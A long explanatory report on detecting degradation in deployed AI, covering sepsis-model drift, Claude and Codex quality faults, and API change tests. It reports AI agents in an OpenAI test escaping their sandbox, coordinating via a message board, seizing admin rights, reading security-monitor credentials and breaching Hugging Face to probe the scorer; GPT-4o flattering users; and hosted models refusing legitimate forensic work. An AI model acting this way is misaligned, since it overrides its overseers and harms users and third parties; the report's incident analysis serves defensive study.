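Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. When they counted each hospitalisation once, by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86. When they judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals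 do to reduce the burden on staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting each stay once makes the model look better than it is. This method ignores false alarms that a sepsis patient triggered earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves little time for the model to raise a false alarm about them. Hour-by-hour results are closer to what a nurse experiences, though they depend on choices such as the eight-hour window.

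Detecting drift in a model's performance requires testing it repeatedly. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version 2 of the sepsis model silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, from March to August 2024. They calculated the AUC for each week and detected no drift. The group had about 240 sepsis cases a week, enough for a usable weekly AUC. Its two smallest hospitals together had only 102 cases over the whole period, or about four a week. Hospitals of that size would need months of data to detect anything less than a severe drop in performance.

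Nobody has yet established that version 2 saves lives. Wong and colleagues did not measure this in their 2026 study, and Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting better outcomes from either version, a before-and-after comparison with a high risk of bias. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2, while more than 100 still used version 1.

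### Late and distorted labels

Testing the model's performance requires a label for each patient that records whether the patient had sepsis. Under the widely used Sepsis-3 definition, a patient must have a suspected infection and a marked worsening of organ function at about the same time. A suspected infection means that doctors ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, with the first dose between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. Organ function can start to worsen up to 24 hours after the suspected infection. It can therefore take days to determine a label, and a patient counts as free of sepsis only at discharge. The typical sepsis patient in the four-system study stayed in the hospital for 6 to 11 days.

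Measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the same scores for the same patients had an AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition based on Medicare's quality rules and 0.85 under the one used for public health statistics. If an analyst switched definitions between two quarterly reports, the model would seem to have drifted.

Measuring performance is harder still because a useful alert changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose that 100 patients trigger alerts and that 20 of them would develop sepsis without extra care. If doctors prevent half of those cases, the records will show 10 cases among 100 alerts, and the model's precision will appear to be 10% instead of 20%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect with a model whose real accuracy never changed. When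 alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the model's measured sensitivity was roughly 40% too low and its measured precision roughly 65% too low, which might lead a hospital to abandon a good model.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. A doctor who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the patient still counts as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this may have inflated their 2026 results. They doubt the effect was large, because the share of patients with sepsis did not change when version 2 was introduced and all four sites had already been using alerts from version 1.

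The two distortions work in opposite directions, so an analyst cannot correct for them by adjusting the figures up or down. The cleanest solution would be to withhold alerts from a random group of patients and measure accuracy on them, but this is hard to defend once doctors rely on the model. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate statistically how many cases the extra treatment prevented. Their method recovered the true accuracy in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. It also handles only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

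They also show that the problem does not affect the share of patients without an alert who develop sepsis, as long as the model affects care only through its alerts. In the invented example above, this share rose from 1.9% to 5.0% when the disease changed, while precision stayed the same. It also rose a little when only the patients changed, so a rise is more a reason to investigate than proof of concept shift. Still, this share seems to be the best single number for a hospital to track.

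### Checking every day without constant false alarms

A hospital that tests for drift every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year if the weekly results are independent (1 − 0.95⁵²). Sequential tests instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, using the same kind of running score that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used to detect stolen weights.

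Prinster and colleagues' method, WATCH, works roughly as follows:

1. For each new case with a known outcome, the program calculates how far off the model's prediction was.
2. It finds the share of reference cases with an error at least as large, and calls this share *p*. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. It bets on the next value of *p*. When it bets that errors are growing, it multiplies its score by 1.5 − *p*. An unusually bad prediction with a *p* of 0.05 multiplies the score by 1.45, and an unusually good one with a *p* of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55.
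4. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 100 times its starting value. Without drift, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1%.

A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If it detects a change in the patients, WATCH starts giving more weight to reference cases that resemble the current ones, so a mild covariate shift need not cause an alarm. If the main alarm goes off anyway, the shift was probably too extreme for this adjustment. An alarm from the main monitor alone suggests a concept shift.

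In tests on survey data about medical spending, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless change in the patients after 500 cases. A standard sequential test raised an alarm, but WATCH adapted and raised none. They also introduced concept shifts in three datasets and compared WATCH with an earlier method that tracks the model's error rate directly, holding both to the same 1% limit on false alarms. WATCH needed an average of 116 cases to detect the shift in the medical spending data, compared with 537 for the earlier method, 190 compared with 603 in bicycle-sharing data, and 173 compared with 803 in superconductor data.

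The University of Michigan handled about 270 visits a day in the 2026 validation, so a delay of 116 cases would last less than half a day. But Prinster and colleagues used sepsis only as an illustration and did not test WATCH on sepsis records. Their three datasets had numerical outcomes. A rare yes-or-no outcome such as sepsis provides less information per case, so the test would probably take longer, and waiting for labels would add to the delay.

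Hospitals that can tolerate an occasional false alarm can use a variant of WATCH with a looser guarantee. On average, at least 20,000 cases will pass before a false alarm, which would take about 10 weeks at Michigan. This variant detected the shift in the spending data after 102 cases instead of 116.

Continually adding new cases to the reference pool can weaken tests of this kind, because cases from after a shift gradually come to look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this test-time contamination. The limit on false alarms covers only alarms that occur by chance. If a hospital tells its doctors to order more cultures, the recorded labels will change, and the test may correctly detect a change that has nothing to do with the model. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites an argument by van Amsterdam and colleagues that an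 effective model should change the world around it, in which case some drift would indicate that the model is working.

### The FDA's request for comment

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that developers evaluate many such devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing hospital. The FDA asked which measures and data sources people use, how they combine automated monitoring with expert review, what triggers a closer evaluation and how they respond when performance falls. It was particularly interested in methods already working at scale in clinical settings. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

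The request imposed no duties, as the FDA stated that it was neither draft nor final guidance and did not propose any change in policy. The FDA also used "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. A rule that did the same could let a manufacturer comply by monitoring inputs alone, which would miss the kind of change that reduced the share of cases caught at the invented hospital from 54% to 31%.

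Few manufacturers seem to have planned for such monitoring. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study by Dolin and colleagues in which about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had a plan for surveillance after deployment. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) adds that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI they use, and that re-evaluation rarely gets funding.

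*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) points out, in discussing models that keep learning, that device regulation traditionally assumes a fixed product. Training a model separately at each organisation raises a similar difficulty, even if the model doesn't change after installation. The 95 organisations using version 2 of the sepsis model in August 2025 may have been running up to 95 different sets of weights, so a good result at one is weak evidence of how the model performs at another.

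## Claude's quality faults of 2025: detecting degradation in a language model service

Unlike a hospital, which eventually learns which of its patients had sepsis, a company that runs a chatbot never finds out whether most of the chatbot's answers were right, so it has to detect degradation in other ways. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse, and Anthropic took weeks to find them. These faults were on Anthropic's side, so a test for drift in the inputs would not have detected them.

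### Three overlapping bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the following causes and dates. Anthropic published the share of affected requests only for the first fault.

| Fault | Dates | Models | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected the routing |
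| Servers produced out-of-place characters and errors | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 (until 28 August), Sonnet 4 | Reversed a configuration change |
| Servers sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Reversed the change, then replaced an approximate calculation with an exact one |

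The first fault involved the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic was preparing servers that would let Sonnet 4 read a million tokens, and its routing software sent some ordinary short requests to them by mistake. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers greatly increased the number of misrouted requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to a wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The postmortem does not explain why these servers handled short requests worse.

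The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault affected how the servers find the most probable candidates for Claude's next token, which on TPUs they did with a fast approximate method. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the top candidate was sometimes dropped, because parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently and so ranked different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which exposed a bug in the approximate method that the workaround had been hiding. The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers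 of requests processed together. It could also appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. It had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released them to small groups first. According to the postmortem, these evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error will usually correct the error when the program fails, so the task counts as a pass even though the user has waited longer and paid for more tokens.

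Testing before release also can't catch a fault in how the live system routes requests, because a test sent to a correctly configured server will pass. Anthropic promised to run its evaluations continuously on the production systems, which means sending a fixed set of test prompts along the same path as customers' requests and watching the scores.

The variety of hardware and cloud platforms also made the pattern harder to see. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and customers reach it directly or through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Two of the faults occurred only on TPUs, while the routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service at its peak and almost none on Google's. One customer might report Thai characters, another a model that seemed less clever, and a third no trouble, so the reports together looked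 like random noise. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's routing change.

Finding a fault in one model did not quickly lead to finding it in the others either. In August, Willison quoted a notice saying that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours, until 28 August, and that Opus 4 had the same problem. The dates match those of the second fault, which continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days.

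Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not look at the failures they needed to reproduce. Software can run some checks without showing anyone the text, such as counting how many answers to English questions contain Thai characters. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

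Customers were less able to diagnose the faults. A trace like the one for the shop's refund agent would have correctly named Sonnet 4 as the model that wrote the answers, but it would not have shown the type of chip or group of servers the model ran on. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing fault began, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, gave customers the dates of the fault.

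### How many test answers it takes

Suppose a model normally gets 80% of test questions right and a fault lowers this to 77%. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of independent trials needed in each group, before and after, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / (0.80 − 0.77)² ≈ 2,940

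The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. The difference in the denominator is squared, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many trials.

A fault that affects few requests is therefore very hard to see in an average. For example, a fault might lower accuracy from 80% to 50% on the requests it affects. The 30-point drop is hypothetical, but two of the shares below are the shares of requests that the routing fault affected at its start and at its peak.

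| Share of requests affected | Overall accuracy | Trials needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.76% | About 440,000 |
| 10% | 77% | About 2,900 |
| 16% | 75.2% | About 1,200 |
| 100% (testing only the faulty servers) | 50% | About 36 |

This is a strong reason to test each group of servers, chip type and software version separately, instead of sending more tests to the service as a whole. The test requests also have to be independent, because with sticky routing a thousand of them in one session might all reach the same healthy server. An operator who tests twenty groups every day also needs sequential tests, as a hospital does, to avoid constant false alarms.

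Outsiders usually have far fewer trials. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that the company Marginlab built in response to the postmortem. It runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. To count as significant, a change has to reach 13.8 percentage points over a day, 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks) or 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks). The tracker would flag a real fall exactly as large as the threshold only about half the time. A four-week average could pick up a lasting three-point fall, but the worst of the routing fault was over within a week.

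Small samples can also lead to false reports of degradation. In April 2026, BridgeBench reported that Claude Opus 4.6's score on its benchmark had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and presented the drop as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. According to BeInCrypto, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft objected that the first test had used six tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks in both tests, he said, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%.

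### OpenAI's search through the Codex systems

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated user complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in autumn 2025. The team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and on successive versions of the Codex program. It also trained statistical models to predict how many users kept using Codex from hour to hour, based on the language model, program version, operating system, server cluster, hardware and other factors. Some older machines did slightly worse in the evaluations, and the retention data gave this result some support, so OpenAI removed those machines.

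User feedback became much more useful once OpenAI could link each report to the hardware that produced the answer. Engineers could then trace a bad conversation through the whole system, and they were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. Reports of answers that switched language mid-sentence led them to a bug in how OpenAI restricted the model's choice of tokens. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, too few to show up in most overall scores. But feedback is a poor measure of how common a fault is, because angry users report more than contented ones and news coverage can set off a wave of complaints.

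OpenAI found several smaller causes rather than a single large one. One was partly a change in how people used Codex. When a conversation gets too long for the context window, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary. More sessions were reaching this point, and the evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each summary. A user whose sessions kept getting longer could therefore have seen the agent get worse even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

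### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic faced a second wave of complaints in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
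- On 26 March, it introduced a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working but gradually forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after a wider set of evaluations included one that showed a 3% drop.

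Much of this repeated the events of 2025. Three changes hit different users at different times, early reports looked like normal variation, and the evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions staff looked at. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

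Anthropic had made some progress. It says it could immediately confirm that its programming interface and underlying servers were unaffected, which narrowed the search to the Claude Code software and related products. It also removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time to measure each one's effect. It now promises to run broad evaluations for every change to those instructions, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version. OpenAI had moved all its staff to the public version of Codex during its own investigation.

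The account doesn't fully explain one finding. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It found that between late February and early March, Claude had begun to read fewer files before editing code. This shift began before the first of Anthropic's three changes. Another possible cause is a February update that let the model decide how much to reason. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the analysis had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the full reasoning from view without reducing it. But any customer with traces of its agent's tool calls can count the files read before each edit without seeing the reasoning.

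Anthropic again said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Still, it chose the medium setting knowing from its own tests that the results would be slightly worse. It had announced the change in Claude Code, where users could restore the earlier setting, but most kept the default.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The August faults did not show up in Anthropic's measurements, whereas OpenAI's measurements of a new version of GPT-4o looked good because the fault raised its scores. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 to ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency to please at the expense of honesty is known as sycophancy.

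OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The evaluations before release generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' and later called this the wrong decision.

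The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings to judge a new model, so a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on them whether or not its answers are good.

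OpenAI noticed the problem within days of releasing the update. On the night of Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was much faster than Anthropic's response in 2025, probably because the fault affected the model's general behaviour and anyone could recognise it in a conversation.

OpenAI then committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, on testers' judgement alone if necessary, even if the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

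An evaluation of flattery has no answer key, so operators commonly use a model grader, a second language model that scores answers against written criteria, such as whether the answer praises a business plan with an obvious flaw. This makes it practical to score thousands of answers a day, but the grader's errors make real changes look smaller and harder to detect. If it misjudges 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, a real fall from 80% to 77% will look like a fall from 74% to 71.6%, and detecting it will take about 5,400 trials in each group instead of 2,900. The operator also has to keep the grader's version fixed, or a change in the grader will look like a change in the product. People should check a sample of the scores too, since the grader may also favor flattering answers.

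### Outside tests of whether the model has changed

Customers can test whether an endpoint behaves as it did last week without access to the provider's servers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for endpoints that return the model's probabilities for its top candidates along with each token. The test sends the letter "x" every hour and asks for one token. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares their averages over 24 consecutive replies with their averages over the next 24. It reports a change only if the difference is large and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level. Hourly testing would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for a method that compares longer texts.

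The team monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers, not including Anthropic, for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of them among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three of the changes involved models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same.

These changes are only suspected because the test cannot distinguish a new model from new chips or software. Of the providers the team asked, Lambda and Nebius would not give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

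Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoided that last limit with a test that needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to start the reply, so that both appear when someone repeats the prompt at the lowest temperature. A tiny change to the model tends to break this tie and make one of the words disappear. The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was confirmed by the public change log of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

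Both tests work best when a change affects every request. At the 0.8% rate of Claude's routing fault, a day's 24 test requests would have had only about a one-in-six chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. A dishonest provider could exploit the same weakness by sending a small share of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a way to detect this by running the advertised model locally and counting the answers that model would have been very unlikely to write. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, a test of 200 short answers detected it 9% of the time if the substitute handled 5% of requests, 33% of the time at 10% and 73% at 25%. Most other substitutes were easier to detect. The method requires the model's weights, so a customer could not use it on Claude.

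Tests like this can also raise false alarms about honest providers, who often change the wording of answers by adding their own standing instructions or adjusting settings. *AgentProv* (2026) found that different standing instructions alone were enough to make text-based tests report a substitution, and it instead compares which tools the model chooses. API-TAIL calibrates its alarm on a range of legitimate settings, and its false alarm rate stayed below 7% on each of 26 apparently honest endpoints.

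Some providers cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers and found one whose "GPT-5" had the characteristics of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model. Models served by established companies can also differ from the originals, though not necessarily because of dishonesty. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave different outputs from the weights Meta had released.

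A provider can also degrade only its answers on certain topics, which a test that sends the letter "x" would not detect. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development, according to a 319-page safety document. Researchers objected that they could no longer tell a poor answer from a deliberately weakened one. Within days, Anthropic apologised and said it would make these restrictions visible to users (Willison, 2026).

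## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: alerts, escalation and reconstruction from logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the public repository for models and datasets. They had been assigned ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and were looking for a way to cheat on it. OpenAI's problem with security alerts was similar to Anthropic's problem with user complaints in 2025, when Anthropic received many complaints about Claude but took weeks to connect them to a cause.

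Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's side comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, after six days at OpenAI's offices.

### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

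The agents were supposed to work separately, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal server. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it, and others soon left notes too. OpenAI and METR call the result a message board. The table shows when people at OpenAI noticed something and what happened as a result.

| Date in 2026 | What the records showed | Who saw it | Why it went no further |
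|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | "An internal team" | OpenAI's account mentions no escalation |
| 27 June | A port sweep, which is a scan for open entry points on a network | On-call responders, after an automatic alert | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An outage of the package server, then signs that somebody had taken administrator rights on it | Incident responders, after an automatic alert | They repaired the server, and testing resumed on 7 July |
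| 11–13 July | Thousands of messages between agents about Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | OpenAI lists no alert for these days |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving access rights | Incident responders, after an automatic alert | They began stopping the test but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | Incident responders | They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies found the link |

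The responders on 27 June probably had the best chance to prevent the intrusion. They traced the port sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The evening before, agents had also taken administrator rights on the server and created two accounts for themselves. The responders seem to have missed this on 27 June, and it was only on 5 July that responders discovered it.

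A port sweep would be alarming on an ordinary office laptop, but it is expected in a test of hacking skill. This may be why the on-call staff let the run continue, though it's hard to be sure. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The alert was correct and a person investigated it under normal procedures, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped. The responders needed a rule that agents in separate tests must never communicate, and someone with the authority to stop the run when agents broke it.

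On 5 July, the responders treated the incident as a server break-in. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, removed the login that all the agents shared and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at this point, or how much the communication mattered. Their own on-call staff had found the board eight days earlier. A leader who knew about both alerts might have asked why the agents kept attacking the server, and would have had less reason to think one repair had solved the problem.

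During the attack, the agents kept most of their plans on OpenAI's own server. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. Most of the messages were written in heavily abbreviated English and stored as folder names. OpenAI had this detailed record during the intrusion, but nobody was reading it.

The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July concerned agents that had begun to take over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this takeover played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between the alert and 17:37, when responders began stopping the test, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A more determined intruder might have tried to use those credentials to stop the tool from detecting their activity.

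Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company a day later, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI finally learned who was behind it. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found, and Hugging Face replied that they were already revoked. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to the news site The Decoder.

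All three of OpenAI's alerts fell on weekends, including the Fourth of July weekend. That may have limited who was available to question a decision.

### How Hugging Face noticed

The attack on Hugging Face also ran over a weekend. Agents first extracted data from one of its production machines at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off their access.

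Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the detection to AI. The company uses a language model to separate real threats from everyday noise in its security signals, and a combination of several signals revealed the break-in. The company later published a forensic report, which the Italian firm noze summarized in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. According to that summary, several security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their severity or combined them in time. Both accounts can be true if the signals were combined late.

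Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that some of the weekend's signals went unaddressed until Monday.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions, grouped into some 6,280 clusters. The report's summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces, explains where the evidence came from. The work went roughly as follows:

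1. The agents had used a server outside both companies as their base. While shutting them out, Hugging Face managed to retrieve some of the logs they had left there.
2. The investigators worked out which commands the entries in those logs represented and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs, such as those of the machines that process datasets.
3. Much of the data the agents had sent was split into pieces and encrypted. With the help of GLM-5.2, a language model with public weights, the investigators deciphered most of it.
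4. They grouped related actions, about three to a cluster on average, and put them in order of time.

The third step made a big practical difference. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the encryption key. A company that stopped after the plain search would have changed only a quarter of its exposed passwords and keys and left the rest usable.

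The logs from the outside server mattered just as much, because without them the reconstruction would have started partway through the intrusion. About 4,900 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before any known access to Hugging Face's production machines, so the company's own logs probably contained little trace of them. Hugging Face recovered only some of the outside server's logs, so the true number of actions is presumably higher than the number recorded. On 11 July the agents performed 7,677 recorded actions, an average of one every 11 seconds, far too many for people to read during an emergency.

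The reconstruction showed what happened much more clearly than who did it or why. Hugging Face describes a single agent, but METR, which had access to OpenAI's records, counted about 700. To Hugging Face, hundreds of agents working through the same outside server could easily look like one.

The two investigations also differ on the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent was trying to steal the solutions to the test. METR could read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many of them had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so there was no legitimate solution to steal. They had also worked out how to generate the codes that counted as proof of success, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, a belief nobody could have inferred from a list of commands.

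### Why hosted models refused the forensic work

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models over the internet. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. According to noze's summary, the guardrails on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus and Fable, treated analysing an exploit the same way as launching one.

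Requests were difficult to filter because an attacker who wants to improve an exploit and an investigator who wants to understand it may send exactly the same text. A filter that checks only the request cannot reliably determine who sent it or how they will use the answer. METR had the same trouble when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to study the incident. OpenAI then gave METR access to the model without its hacking filters, which METR calls crucial for its work. Providers could exempt other investigators in a similar way, but they would have to vet them beforehand, because a company has no time to apply for an exemption during a break-in.

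Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the model let it do in hours what would normally take days, and it advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns security teams not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material. A company could test its tools in an afternoon by giving them the logs of an old attack.

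### What "no evidence" can mean

On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (small apps that users host on the site). It also said it had verified that its published software was clean. The second claim is stronger because the company compared the published files with their expected hashes, which would have revealed any change. The strength of the first claim depends on whether the logs would have captured any tampering.

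According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to the code) or branches (separate working copies). But OpenAI's report describes an agent that modified a private repository and proposed the change for review, after which the proposal was closed and the branch deleted. noze's article also mentions such a proposal. Presumably the review meant that nothing unauthorised remained, which is reassuring for users but different from finding that no unauthorised changes had been made. An investigator who examined only the current state of the repository would have missed the episode because the branch had been deleted, but the log of changes would still have shown it.

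In mid-July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. By the end of the month, it had concluded that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test, and that the only customer records they had read were operational data about searches. According to noze, network records ruled out bulk copying of one internal database. A large transfer shows up in such records even if nobody can read its contents, but copying a few rows might not, so the records are weaker evidence that nothing at all was taken.

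Companies could make these statements more useful by naming the records they searched, the period those records cover and the kinds of access the records would not show. For example, a customer learns much more from "We found no sign of tampering in complete change logs for 9 to 13 July" than from "we found no evidence of tampering".

### Checking OpenAI's own records

METR's team had better material than Hugging Face had. OpenAI gave it a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. METR still had to spend much of its effort establishing how far it could trust the records.

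To find out how much was missing, the team picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this, it estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest had been lost when the agents' virtual computers were reset. This test takes little effort and works whenever two logs should contain the same events. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

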